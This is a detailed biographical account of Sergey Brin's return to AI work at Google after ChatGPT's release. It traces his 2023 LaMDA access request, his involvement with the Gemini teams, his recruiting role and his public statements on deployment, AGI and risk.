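# Sergey Brin's return to hands-on AI work at Google after ChatGPT

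## Google's alarm over ChatGPT and Brin's first steps back, December 2022 to February 2023

Sergey Brin founded Google with Larry Page in 1998 and held senior posts there, and later at its parent company Alphabet, until December 2019. Three years later OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. This alarmed Google's management, and by early 2023 Brin was taking part in the company's AI work again. He has stayed involved since. At first he worked alongside the teams that build Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and by 2026, if press reports are right, he had a great deal of informal influence over the whole AI programme. Much of this account relies on employees who spoke to reporters without permission, and on Brin's own statements, often made long afterwards.

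### What Brin gave up in 2019 and what he kept

On 3 December 2019 Alphabet announced that Brin was stepping down as president and Page as chief executive, effective immediately (Alphabet, 2019). Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, would run both companies. Both founders would remain shareholders and board members. In their farewell, *A letter from Larry and Sergey*, they compared themselves to "proud parents" who would offer advice but no "daily nagging", and argued that the group no longer needed "two CEOs and a President". Brin planned to spend his retirement studying physics in cafés, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work* (2026).

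Brin kept his voting power at Alphabet through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, compared with one for Class A shares. On 6 April 2026 he held about 359 million Class B shares, or 42.9% of that class, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). That is roughly 5.4% of all voting shares, but it gives him 25.3% of the votes. Page has 27.4%, so together they can outvote all other shareholders. Brin also sits on the board's executive committee, whose only other members are Page and Pichai. He is not an executive officer of the company.

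Brin officially manages nobody, but he and Page can together decide who sits on the board, which appoints the chief executive. Any engineer who hears from Brin presumably knows this, so "informal" is an imprecise word for whatever influence he has.

When Brin left, Google had two main AI research groups: Google Brain, which had begun in the company's experimental laboratory X, and DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. Google merged them into Google DeepMind in April 2023. While he was still president, Brin had praised both as "centers of excellence" in Alphabet's *2017 Founders' Letter*. The letter came out in late April 2018, as the date on The Register's *Google founder Sergey Brin promises to protect humanity from AI* (2018) confirms.

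In that letter Brin called the revival of AI the most significant development in computing in his lifetime, and said neural networks had been "a forgotten footnote" when he and Page started out. He listed eleven uses Alphabet had found for the technology, including translation, self-driving cars and diagnosing diabetic eye disease. The closest to a chatbot were speech for the Google Home speaker and a feature that suggested short replies to emails. He asked how such tools would affect employment, whether anyone could understand how they worked, whether they were fair or safe, and how they might manipulate people. He pointed to research on these questions but did not claim it had settled them, and he expected Alphabet to lead the field in ethics as well as technology.

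### Why a company with its own chatbot was alarmed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced its own conversational language model, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), in 2021. It had let some people try a test version in 2022, but unlike OpenAI, it had not opened its model to the general public. Google's employees therefore knew that the company already had the same kind of technology as its rival.

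At a company-wide meeting in December, one of the most popular questions from staff was whether Google had missed an opportunity, given that it had "had Lamda for a while". According to an account on the technology news site Slashdot, Pichai and Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar capabilities but was holding back because of the "reputational risk". They argued that people have to be able to trust Google's answers, so a mistake would hurt it more than it would hurt a start-up. Pichai added that the company had "a lot" planned for 2023 and needed to be both "bold and responsible".

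The argument had some substance, because language models state false things fluently and people use Google's main product to find out what is true. LaMDA had also already embarrassed the company. In 2022 Google fired an engineer who had published a conversation in which the model falsely claimed to have human-like consciousness (Fortune, 2023). Google had earlier pushed out some prominent researchers who were studying the risks of such models, which makes it harder to attribute its slowness to caution alone. Brin later took a harsher view, saying in December 2025 that Google had been "too scared" to bring chatbots to people, as reported in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin: Google 'messed up' by underinvesting in AI*.

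Management cited reputation to staff as the reason for waiting, but Google also had a financial reason. It earns most of its income from advertising, much of it from ads beside search results. Nico Grant and Cade Metz noted in a December 2022 New York Times article on Google's response that a user who gets the perfect answer to every query has no reason to click on an ad. A good chatbot from OpenAI could therefore take searches away from Google, while a good chatbot from Google could make the searches it kept less profitable. ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search* (2023), citing the Times, reported that the business at stake brought in $149 billion a year. Both reasons made waiting look sensible as long as every other company waited too, but OpenAI had now released ChatGPT.

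### The code red and the founders' meetings

News of Google's "code red", an internal alarm signaling that staff should drop other work, came out three weeks after ChatGPT did. It is a little unclear who raised it. Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red' amid the rising popularity* (2022), which followed the Times, attributed it to "management", while ETCentric later credited Pichai personally.

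The next events are better documented, because Grant and Metz had a memo and an audio recording. Pichai had joined a series of meetings to define Google's AI strategy and had upended the work of numerous groups. Google moved people from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI prototypes and products ahead of a conference it was expected to hold in May. Some of the people whose job was to guard against harm were therefore now expected to help release products. Google also told employees to build tools that make artwork and other images, a field in which OpenAI's DALL-E already had more than three million users.

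On 20 January 2023, Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin For AI* relayed a new Times article, by Grant alone, which reported that Pichai had called in Page and Brin. The founders had held several meetings with executives in December, reviewed the company's AI strategy, and approved plans to add more chatbot features to the search engine. Tabahriti, in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*, also wrote that the invitation came from Pichai. On this account, the founders did not return on their own initiative.

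It is unclear what "approved" means here, since neither man had held an executive post for three years. They may have given formal consent as directors, or only agreed informally during a presentation. The article's two sources on the meetings were not authorised to discuss them, and may not have distinguished between the two.

*Google Calls in Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I* (Grant, 2023) reported that Google intended to unveil more than 20 new AI products during 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features. This information came from a slide presentation as well as two unnamed people, so the evidence for the product plans is better than the evidence for what the founders did. There is no sign that Page or Brin thought up the 20 products. D. Sivakumar, a former Google research director who had co-founded a search start-up, told the Times that it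 was "a moment of significant vulnerability for Google". He was by then a competitor of sorts, but few people at Google seem to have disagreed.

Reports up to this point describe Brin and Page as a pair who received the same invitation and went to the same meetings. Nothing suggests that Brin was more eager than Page. In August 2026, Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) said that Brin in particular had worked to motivate the staff during this period. At the time, the first sign of a difference between the two men was a piece of office paperwork.

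### The access request of 24 January 2023

Four days after the Times article, Brin filed a request for access to the data behind LaMDA. Forbes first reported the request, based on screenshots and sources inside the company. Articles that relayed its report include Slashdot's *Back At Google Again, Cofounder Sergey Brin Just Filed His First Code Request* and Business Insider's *Sergey Brin appears to make first request in years to access Google* (2023).

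The request was a changelist, or CL, Google's name for a proposed change to its shared code. An engineer submits the exact edit for other engineers to review, and those who are satisfied reply "LGTM", for "looks good to me". The edit takes effect only after that review.

Brin's changelist edited two lines of a configuration file to add his username. These files hold software settings, such as access permissions, and none of a model's mathematics. A person who had seen the request said it was meant to give Brin access to LaMDA's training data.

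Several dozen engineers approved the two-line edit, far more than it needed. Some of them worked outside the team concerned, and the same person thought they just wanted to be able to say they had reviewed the co-founder's code. An anonymous Slashdot commenter, who claimed to have worked at Google for eleven years, wrote that employees do this whenever a changelist is controversial or very popular, which is weak evidence but consistent with that explanation.

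Other employees were less pleased. One commented "Fix Google First" and another "At least talk to us". Google had announced that same month that it would lay off 12,000 people, about 6% of its workforce, and Business Insider suggested that the first comment might refer to the cuts. That reading is plausible, because Brin, a billionaire, had appeared in the code review system days after thousands of colleagues learned they were losing their jobs.

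The date of the request and the detail that it was for LaMDA data come from the screenshots, and two people separately connected the request with LaMDA. The two lines and the username come from only one person. Business Insider wrote only that Brin "appeared" to have made his first such request in years, and Google did not immediately respond when the publication asked for comment.

If the account is right, Brin's request for the training data, made through the channel that ordinary engineers use, is good evidence that he wanted to look at it himself. He had already met with executives several times in December and could have had another briefing if he wanted one. The request seems to have involved little technical work, and it does not establish that he ever opened the data, let alone trained a model or wrote any of its code.

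The wording of the coverage probably helped give many readers a different impression. Brin edited a configuration file to request access to training data, and did not touch the model's code. Slashdot's headline said he had filed a "code request", which could refer to any of these. Business Insider's headline mentioned access to Google code, but its article described a request for data. The article also said that Brin's access "was followed by a small technical change", which implies that he changed something after gaining access, when the change was the request itself. ET Edge Insights went further and presented the episode as Brin's return to coding.

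On 6 February, thirteen days after the request, Pichai announced Bard, a public chatbot that ran on LaMDA, and Microsoft showed its own AI search engine the next day. The timing made it easy to overstate Brin's return to coding. When someone asked him in 2024 whether he was personally writing code, he replied, "I'm not actually writing code, to be perfectly honest," according to the transcript *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)*. He then added that he wrote a little every once in a while, and that nobody would be very impressed by it.

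## What Brin did with the Gemini teams in 2023 and 2024, as others reported it

In April 2023, Google merged its two AI groups into Google DeepMind, with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis as chief executive. The new division worked on Gemini, a general-purpose model that Google hoped would rival OpenAI's GPT-4. Most accounts by colleagues and reporters of Brin's work in 2023 and 2024 are about Gemini.

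### The merger and the decision to build Gemini

Before the merger, the two groups were building large general-purpose models separately. Oriol Vinyals led some of this work at DeepMind, and Jeff Dean helped steer Google's PaLM and PaLM 2 models. Dean came to think the separation was "silly" and wrote a half-page memo arguing that Google was dividing its best ideas and computing power among teams that hardly collaborated. He recalled the memo more than three years later in a conversation with Vinyals and other Gemini leaders, according to an edited transcript, The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. "Gemini" is Latin for "twins", and Dean said the name refers to the two groups coming together. Vinyals thought work on Gemini had begun in early 2023, which would be slightly before the formal merger.

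Pichai gave his own explanation of the merger in June 2025 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). He said Brain ran many different projects that had grown from the bottom up, while DeepMind had a strong vision of how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He compared the merger to combining Stanford and MIT into one great department. He said Dean wanted to leave management and return to research, so Hassabis was the natural person to run the new division.

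Neither Pichai nor the Gemini leaders mentioned Brin when they explained these decisions. Brin was a director of Alphabet and had been attending strategy meetings, so he very likely knew about the merger in advance, but nothing here suggests the merger was his idea.

### Three to four days a week in Mountain View

Kruppa and Seetharaman gave the fullest account of what Brin did next in *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google* (Wall Street Journal, 20 July 2023). They reported that in recent months he had generally been coming to the Mountain View offices three to four days a week. He had attended AI meetings in late 2022, but was now there more often and more intensely involved. He spent much of his time sitting beside AI researchers in Charleston East, a new building where Pichai also had an office.

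According to the article, Brin worked closely with a group of researchers building Gemini and discussed technical matters such as "loss curves" with them. He convened weekly discussions of new AI research with Google employees. He also intervened in personnel matters, including the hiring of sought-after researchers. Both founders had sat in on meetings to review the AI products Google was preparing for its May developer conference, but the article describes only Brin as a regular presence after that.

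Kruppa and Seetharaman attributed nearly all of this to "people familiar with the matter" or to current and former employees, without naming them or saying how many there were. Google said on the record only that Brin had no formal new role beyond being a co-founder and board member, and neither confirmed nor denied the rest. Brin's spokeswoman did not respond. The claim that Pichai was excited about Brin's involvement and had encouraged it came from one unnamed person "familiar with his thinking".

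Many other outlets repeated the attendance figure, which can make it look better supported than it is. 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin taking more active AI role at Google* (2023), Android Authority (2023) and Fortune (2025) all took it from the Journal. Some coverage also slightly exaggerated Brin's activities. Business Insider wrote that he had been "steering" the hiring of researchers, whereas the Journal had reported that he intervened in it.

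I would still take the figure as roughly right.

 Brin was working in full view of a building of colleagues, who could easily have contradicted it, and Google did not dispute it.

### Technical review and loss curves

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. During training, the software compares these predictions with the actual next token. The loss on that token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, measured in nats, and a loss curve plots that average as training goes on.

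An average loss *L* corresponds to a probability of e^(−*L*). If a model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.0 nats per token (illustrative numbers, not Gemini's), the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct next token rises from e^(−3), about 5%, to e^(−2), about 13.5%. A model that gave the correct token 50% on one occasion and 0.5% on the next would also have a loss of about 3.0, even though the ordinary average of those two probabilities is about 25%. Confident mistakes therefore raise the loss sharply.

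In a healthy run, the loss curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. A sudden spike, or a plateau that comes too early, may mean something is wrong, perhaps a bad batch of data or a setting that makes the model change too much at each step. Teams also measure the loss on text they have kept out of training. If that loss rises while the training loss keeps falling, the model is memorising its training data.

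Hardware faults can also spoil a training run. In *Gemini* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, the Gemini Team wrote that chips occasionally produce wrong results without reporting an error. This is very rare on any one chip, but the team used so many that it expected such errors to affect training every week or two. It had to replay computations exactly to find the faulty machines.

Loss curves also help a team choose between designs. It can train two small models that differ in one way, using the same computing budget, and see which reaches the lower loss. The comparison is fair only if both models divide text into tokens in the same way and are tested on the same text. The Gemini Team chose its mixture of training data through experiments on smaller models.

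The most valuable use is probably forecasting, because a full-sized run is too expensive to repeat often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three small models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, reach losses of 3.0, 2.7 and 2.46, and that the team estimates no model could get below 1.5. The excess over that floor shrinks by a fifth each time, from 1.5 to 1.2 to 0.96. A fourth model with ten times the computing power of the third should reach about 2.27. If its loss gets stuck at 2.4, the team has a reason to look for a fault.

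Hoffmann and colleagues published a more careful version of this method in 2022. They modelled the loss as *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the number of training tokens, *E* is the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to smaller runs. A team can then find the *N* and *D* with the lowest predicted loss for its budget. The Gemini Team followed this approach to decide how many tokens to use for its largest models.

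Someone who discusses loss curves with researchers could be helping to decide whether to stop a very expensive run, or just asking how it is going. Pichai described something closer to the second when he told Fridman that Brin was often among the researchers, "just looking at getting an update on the model, seeing the loss curves". Pichai was speaking in 2025 and gave no dates, but he was describing how the merged teams regained their energy, and his account matches what the Journal's sources said two years earlier.

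Technical review is therefore the best supported of Brin's activities, because several unnamed employees and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described it. There is good evidence that he was present and followed the technical work, but neither Pichai nor the Journal gave an example of a technical decision he changed.

### Recruiting and the return of Noam Shazeer

Google had reason to want help with hiring because several researchers who wrote its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had left and raised hundreds of millions of dollars for competing start-ups. One of them, Noam Shazeer, quit in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot he had developed. He founded Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas, who had led Google's work on LaMDA, the model Brin asked for access to in January 2023.

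In August 2024 Google brought both men back. It paid Character.AI about $2.7 billion, people with knowledge of the deal told the Wall Street Journal, in an article partly republished by OODA Loop. Officially the payment was for a licence to Character.AI's technology, but people at Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for it. He became one of three people leading work on the next version of Gemini and left again in 2026.

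The price also comes from a single newspaper's unnamed sources, whom outlets such as PYMNTS later cited in *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* allows a rough check. It puts the payment to investors at $88 a share, about two and a half times the share price in a funding round that had valued the company at $1 billion. That implies around $2.5 billion for the whole company, close to the reported sum. Much of the money therefore went to shareholders rather than paying for one engineer, although Shazeer made hundreds of millions from his stake.

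Brin "played a key role" in bringing back Shazeer, who had first joined Google in 2000, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, which summarised the Journal's report. This could mean that he phoned Shazeer, took part in the negotiations, or argued for the price inside Google.

The evidence that Brin helped with recruiting is fairly good, though slightly weaker than the evidence that he took part in technical review. Two Journal articles, published more than a year apart, link him to hiring, and the second concerns Shazeer, who returned to Google. But no named colleague has confirmed Brin's part in the deal, and Google might have rehired Shazeer without him.

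### Removing obstacles

There is little evidence that Brin removed obstacles for researchers in this period, though a founder with a quarter of the votes might be expected to. Kruppa and Seetharaman reported that some researchers saw his involvement as an endorsement of their work and "a helpful intervention during a transitional period", but they gave no example of an obstacle he removed.

The merger may explain what those researchers meant. Hassabis and many other Google DeepMind executives worked from London, the new division's centre of power, and Dean recalled that the eight-hour time difference made collaboration hard. Researchers in California may have been glad to have a co-founder sitting near them. His presence would have helped morale and perhaps given them another route to Pichai, without Brin having to overrule anybody.

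Hassabis later told Fortune (2026) that the founders' hands-on return had "been fantastic", and the magazine reported that their return had helped to push Google's technical boundaries and secure the resources for training its largest models. Computing power is scarce even at Google, so help in securing it would count as removing an obstacle. But Hassabis was speaking in February 2026, about Page as well as Brin, and he did not say when this help began. He and Pichai also work for a company that the two founders can control, and neither had much to gain from criticizing Brin.

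### Writing code and the credit in the Gemini paper

Current and former employees told the Journal that Brin had needed to catch up with recent developments in AI and "hasn't contributed significantly to coding projects". These seem to be much the same kind of sources as those who described his other work, and people who wanted to flatter him would be unlikely to volunteer this. Their account covers only the period up to July 2023 and doesn't rule out small contributions.

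Five months later, Google published the first Gemini paper, which credits Brin as a "Core Contributor". Some readers took the credit as proof of a much larger role. Business Insider's *Google confirms that its cofounder Sergey Brin played a key role in* (2023) is more cautious in its text than in its headline, using "hinted" and "appears" instead of "confirms". Google had not responded to its request for comment.

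The Gemini Team defined a core contributor as someone who "had significant impact throughout the project." This role ranked above an ordinary contributor, who was only partially involved, and below the leads, who were responsible for particular sub-teams. Brin was not a lead. Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu led the programme, and Dean and Vinyals were its overall technical leads.

The list has several hundred core contributors in random order, and the team said all contributions within each role were equal. That cannot be literally true of so many people, and it means the list can't be used to compare Brin with anyone else on it. Leads are generally listed with an area, such as text or data, but Brin and the other core contributors are not. He could have earned the credit by reviewing results and recruiting people, without writing any code. His colleagues may also have found it awkward to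 leave him out.

The credit is nevertheless the only document from the period in which Google itself put Brin on the Gemini team. The phrase "throughout the project" supports the Journal's account of steady involvement and extends it to the end of 2023. It is also consistent with employees' statements that he had written little code, and no colleague has described a substantial piece of Gemini's code as his.

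## Brin's own account of the return and the work

Brin explained his return to Google in August 2023 at a hackathon at AGI House, a shared home for AI founders in Hillsborough, south of San Francisco. He had not given an interview for years, and was taking questions from about 200 people to fill time before another speaker arrived. He said that he had been "pretty much retired" around the start of the pandemic, that he had never known such a revolutionary time in computing, and that "I didn't want to miss out". He also mentioned that he didn't get paid. Heath quoted his remarks in *Why Google's co-founder left retirement to work on AI*, using a recording from an attendee.

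He has given roughly the same reason ever since, but his later accounts add details about when he went back and what Google had done wrong.

### The image-generation failure

Brin returned to AGI House on 2 March 2024, when developers were there to try Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Newsio's *Google co-founder Sergey Brin says in rare public appearance* (2024). Asked whether he wanted to build AGI, he said yes, and that he "kind of came out of retirement" because the trajectory of AI was so exciting. This wording comes from *Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)*, a machine-made transcript that misspells Google's Bard as "Bars", but the cleaned-up version in Ben's Bites' *Google's Co-founder answers questions about Gemini and AGI* is nearly the same.

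The first question that day was about Gemini's images. In February, users had found that the model drew people of various races where this was historically inaccurate, for example among German soldiers of 1943, and Google had stopped it from generating images of people. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range would be wrong.

"We definitely messed up on the image generation," Brin said, blaming mostly a lack of thorough testing. *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) also quotes this remark. Poor testing explains why Google released the model with the fault, but not how the fault got there. Brin was franker about Gemini's text, which people had begun to test after seeing the images. He said Google hadn't fully understood why the text leaned left in many cases, and that it hadn't intended this.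 After a week of repairs, he expected Gemini to do at least 80% better on the cases Google had tested. He added that any company's model will produce strange text if people test it hard enough, which is true, though it was also a convenient defense for Google that week.

He told the developers that 1.5 Pro, known inside Google as "Goldfish", had begun as one step in a "scaling ladder", a series of increasingly large training runs. It turned out far more capable than the team had expected, so Google decided to let people try it straight away, which it had been much slower to do with LaMDA.

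### "Too timid to deploy"

Brin talked about that slowness in September 2024 at the All-In Summit, a conference run by the hosts of a technology and investment podcast. His interviewer, David Friedberg, had heard from several people that Google engineers once held back Gemini's ability to write code because they feared it would make mistakes, until Brin told them to release it. Brin said he didn't remember the specifics but was not surprised. The story is therefore still second-hand, though Brin clearly agreed with its point.

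In the transcript *In conversation with Sergey Brin*, Brin said that Google had more or less invented modern language models with its transformer paper, but that "we were too timid to deploy them". He acknowledged "a lot of good reasons" for this, since the models make mistakes and say embarrassing things. But he thought the technology was too useful to hide until it was perfect, and that a company should release it, say clearly that it will sometimes get things badly wrong, and accept some embarrassment. Pichai and Dean had cited such mistakes in December 2022 as a reason to wait.

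At Stanford in December 2025, Brin said Google had "underinvested" after publishing the transformer paper. The company had not taken it seriously enough or necessarily put money into scaling up computing power, according to Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025). He repeated that Google had also been scared of releasing chatbots, and he credited OpenAI with a "super smart insight".

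Brin said at the All-In Summit that Google was "quite a ways behind" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Underinvestment explains this gap much better than timidity does. If Google had only been timid, it would have had a model as good as ChatGPT ready to release, which is close to what Pichai and Dean told their staff.

Brin was president of Alphabet for more than two years after the transformer paper, so some of the responsibility was his. He said "we" throughout and did not discuss his own part in those years. He told the Stanford audience that Dean's neural-network project had started in Google X, the division Brin ran, and that he let Dean do whatever he wanted. When Dean reported that the software could tell cats from dogs, Brin replied, "oh, okay, cool". He also argued that Google was well placed to recover because of its early work on neural networks, its own chips and its data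 centres.

### The work as Brin describes it

Brin has consistently been modest about his code. In March 2024, he said that the bits he wrote were for debugging, understanding how a model worked, or analysing its performance slightly differently, and that he sometimes had an AI write them because he was "rusty".

In September 2024, Brin said he was working at Google "pretty much every day". Shibu (2024), in *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Is Back at the Company*, called this his first public confirmation that he was back and working on AI, but Brin had said as much at AGI House in March, and had discussed his reasons for returning there the year before.

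As an example of the work, Brin described testing how good Google's models were at Sudoku. He had a model write a program that generated puzzles, fed them to the model and scored the answers. It's a reasonable small test because a program can make as many puzzles as needed and check each solution without a human. Brin discussed the idea with some engineers, and half an hour later he had it working. They were "kind of impressed", he said, because they didn't use AI for their own coding as much as he thought they should.

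He went into more detail in an interview with the All-In hosts in Miami, published by The Singju Post as *Transcript of Sergey Brin's Interview at All-In Live from Miami*. The transcript is dated 20 May 2025, but Brin was on stage in California that day, so that is probably the publication date. One of the hosts had heard that Brin's code submissions "freaked everybody out". Brin answered that he had needed to add himself to get access to some things, and had submitted "a minor CL here or there". He gave no date, but his account fits the LaMDA access request of January 2023 very well and supports the view that the request was about permissions.

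Brin said in Miami that he had put most of his effort into two stages of building a model. He had been "deeply involved" in pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns to predict text, and had run "little baby experiments", mostly for fun and so that he could say he had done it. More recently he had moved towards post-training, which trains the model to follow instructions and, in newer models, to reason at length before it answers. He was glad to have no real executive responsibilities and to be free to look into "every little pocket" of the company.

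Two of his stories suggest that he had more power than an engineer with no executive responsibilities. An internal Google page listed which tools engineers could and could not use for coding, and Gemini was among the forbidden ones. Brin had "a big fight" with the people responsible, then took the matter to a manager he jokingly accepted as his boss, and the rule was removed. He also once asked an AI tool which member of a work chat deserved promotion. It picked a young engineer he had not noticed. He mentioned her to her manager, and he believed she was then promoted.

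Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* that Hassabis has described Brin as "in the weeds, programming". Brin's own account is less flattering and more specific, so it is better evidence of how much he codes.

Brin's latest description of his job comes from a third session at AGI House, in 2026. CEOInterviews.AI's *Sergey Brin: Where Frontier AI Is Headed* (2026) dates the video 3 June, but AGI House's newsletter puts the event eleven days after Google's developer conference, around 30 May. Brin said there that people were exaggerating how much his presence had helped Gemini and, according to CEOInterviews.AI's summary, called himself a "rabble rouser". A Chinese account, Yara's *谢尔盖·布林现身"开放麦"* (2026), gives a longer version of his answer. In it, Brin says that Koray Kavukcuoglu organised the teams and delivered the models,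 while he kept asking Kavukcuoglu whether they were really doing what they should and pointed out neglected priorities and ideas. He admitted that this could be disruptive. The exact English wording of that answer is uncertain, but Yara's text closely matches the English transcript where they overlap.

### Rivalry and the first AGI

Friedberg suggested in 2024 that there was so much value to create with AI that the contest between companies hardly mattered. Brin agreed about the value but said that competition was "very helpful". He volunteered that Google had just spent a couple of weeks at the top of a public leaderboard of language models, and said he was not bragging.

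Brin addressed his return more directly on 20 May 2025 at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, where he joined an interview with Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. The interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, asked whether he had come back because of the race to build powerful AI. Brin said that no computer scientist should be retired at such a time, a remark that appears at the top of *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (Kantrowitz, 2025). He would not attribute his return to the race, but he said Google fully intended Gemini to reach AGI first.

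VentureBeat's *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise appearance* treated Brin's remark as the first time a Google executive had openly stated an intention to win. Brin was not an executive, and the remark was half a sentence in a light-hearted conversation, but he chose to add it. He expected one company or country to reach AGI first and others to follow, because AI companies quickly copy each other's advances.

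Kantrowitz also asked whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said before, and Hassabis said just after. Brin joked that he could ask for it but Hassabis had to deliver it. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) reasonably combined the two dates.

The two men probably meant different things by AGI, however. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Hassabis had just said that an AGI would have to be capable of everything the best human minds in history had done, including Einstein's physics and Mozart's music, and so consistent that a team of experts would need months to find an obvious hole in it. Brin offered no definition that day. In 2026 he said that he thought of AGI as AI that "can actually improve itself", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It*, but he conceded that people who wanted it to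 do anything a person can do were probably more correct. A system could meet Brin's definition by taking over AI research and still be unable to cook a meal. The small gap between the two forecasts is therefore little evidence of how far the men disagreed. Brin's forecast was also a quick answer to an either-or question, and he gave no probability.

Brin became more interested in AI self-improvement between 2024 and 2026. In March 2024 he called the idea "very exciting" but thought AI could improve code without human guidance only in very limited domains. He would use Gemini to work on its own code, with a person helping. Two years later he had spent less time with Google's new video model than his audience had, because he was "deep into self-improvement game". Yara said the Gemini team was by then concentrating on using its tools to build better tools, for instance by having AI generate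 training data. Brin thought something close to today's transformers could become AGI, but he called this a guess.

### When the return began, and why

Brin begins the story of his return earlier than most press accounts, which start with ChatGPT. He told the Stanford students that he felt himself "spiraling" and "not being sharp" in retirement once the pandemic had closed the cafés. Google's offices were closed too, but some employees went back after "a number of months", and he began to join them occasionally. He then spent more and more time on "what later became called Gemini". He gave no year, but Google required most of its staff to return for part of the week from April 2022 and let volunteers in before that, so on this account his first visits came well before ChatGPT.

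In the Miami interview, Brin gave the same order of events but added that he had met a man called Dan, who worked at OpenAI, at a small party. Dan asked him what he was doing with himself during the greatest transformation in the history of computer science. Brin said that he had "already started kind of going into the office a little bit", and that he decided Dan was right.

Both versions can be true if Brin started visiting the office before he started working seriously on AI. Work on Gemini began only around the beginning of 2023, so he can't have been doing it when the offices reopened. His Stanford answer puts the two events in a single sentence, though they were perhaps a year or more apart. His request for access to LaMDA's data, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out, also suggests a late start, because anyone closely involved in the company's language models during 2022 would probably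 have had access already.

That timing is the best reason to think ChatGPT mattered to him, whatever he believed his motive was. He did not mention Pichai's invitation or the December 2022 strategy meetings in any of these talks. The party may have taken place before or after ChatGPT's release, but either way somebody from OpenAI helped persuade him. His dates are also imprecise. He has said more than once that he retired a month before COVID hit, but he stepped down about three months before American offices closed.

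Brin always gives curiosity as his reason for returning. According to Ynetnews, he said at Google I/O in May 2024 that he wanted to "be a part of that". At the All-In Summit, he again spoke of not wanting to miss out. He may well mean it, since he had planned to spend his retirement on physics. He has never given rivalry as his reason, and he declined to when Kantrowitz suggested it. He expressed regret mainly at Stanford, about both his retirement and Google's investment.

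Brin's emphasis shifts with his audience. He spoke mostly about excitement to founders and developers, about leaderboards to the podcast hosts, and about a bad time in his life to students. This is weak evidence that he tailors his story, because the questions also differed. His "spiraling" remark was part of his answer to a student who asked what makes a good life, and interviewers who ask about a race usually get an answer about the race.

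### What Brin said about AI risk

In his 2018 letter to shareholders, Brin had asked whether AI would be safe and how it might manipulate people. After his return, he usually talked about risk because someone else had raised it, and he usually discussed ordinary faults. At AGI House in March 2024, he called models' tendency to make things up a "big problem right now". Google was reducing it gradually, and he hoped for a breakthrough that would bring it close to zero but didn't think anyone could count on one. He found misinformation harder, because people disagree about what it is and anyone can adjust an open model to produce falsehoods. He therefore thought it was important to be able to detect AI-generated material. He also said that AI was not yet ready to answer every medical question, and guessed that it would make software more secure on balance, since it doesn't get lazy about writing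 tests.

At the All-In Summit, the only risks Brin discussed were mistakes and embarrassment, and nobody asked him about anything worse. His remedy was to release the models with a plain warning. A warning works well enough for errors that users notice, but it does much less about errors they miss or harm to people who never chose to use the product.

The hosts in Miami asked about Page's old comment that humans were a stepping stone in evolution. Brin first joked about nerds drinking too much wine, then said that AI was already better than him at some mathematics and coding. He said this didn't bother him because he used it as a tool, but that he might "look at it differently" if the systems became more capable.

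At Google I/O in 2025, Brin added nothing when Hassabis said that the first AGI systems must be reliable and safe, or when Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he was not trying to cause an "uncontrolled" intelligence explosion.

In December 2025, Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, asked Brin whether people were ready for the speed of AI's progress. Brin acknowledged "doom and gloom forecasts here and there" but thought that people were getting great use out of the technology. He said the systems were "periodically dumb enough that you're always like supervising them anyway", and that nobody knew whether there was a ceiling to intelligence. If there is no ceiling, his reassurance won't hold for long, because people will have less reason to supervise AI as it makes fewer obvious mistakes.

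CEOInterviews.AI lists no questions about safety from the 2026 session. When asked what would be left for people to do, Brin pointed out that they still play chess and Go, and have played Go better since a computer beat the champions. When asked what would come after AGI, he had no answer and said that everybody was "pretty focused on accelerating the growth in AI right now". By then, according to Yara, the Gemini team was looking at whether AI could help monitor its training runs. This monitoring was part of the supervision that Brin had told the Stanford students people were always doing.

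## Brin's growing influence over Gemini, 2025 and 2026

In late February 2025 Brin sent the Gemini team a memo about winning "the final race to A.G.I." The New York Times reported on it that week, according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says 'final race to A.G.I. is afoot'*, and The Verge published the full text in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*. Brin wrote the memo for colleagues, not the public, so it is probably the best evidence of what he wanted from them. It is also more openly competitive than his talks. At Google I/O three months later, he would not say that the race had brought him back.

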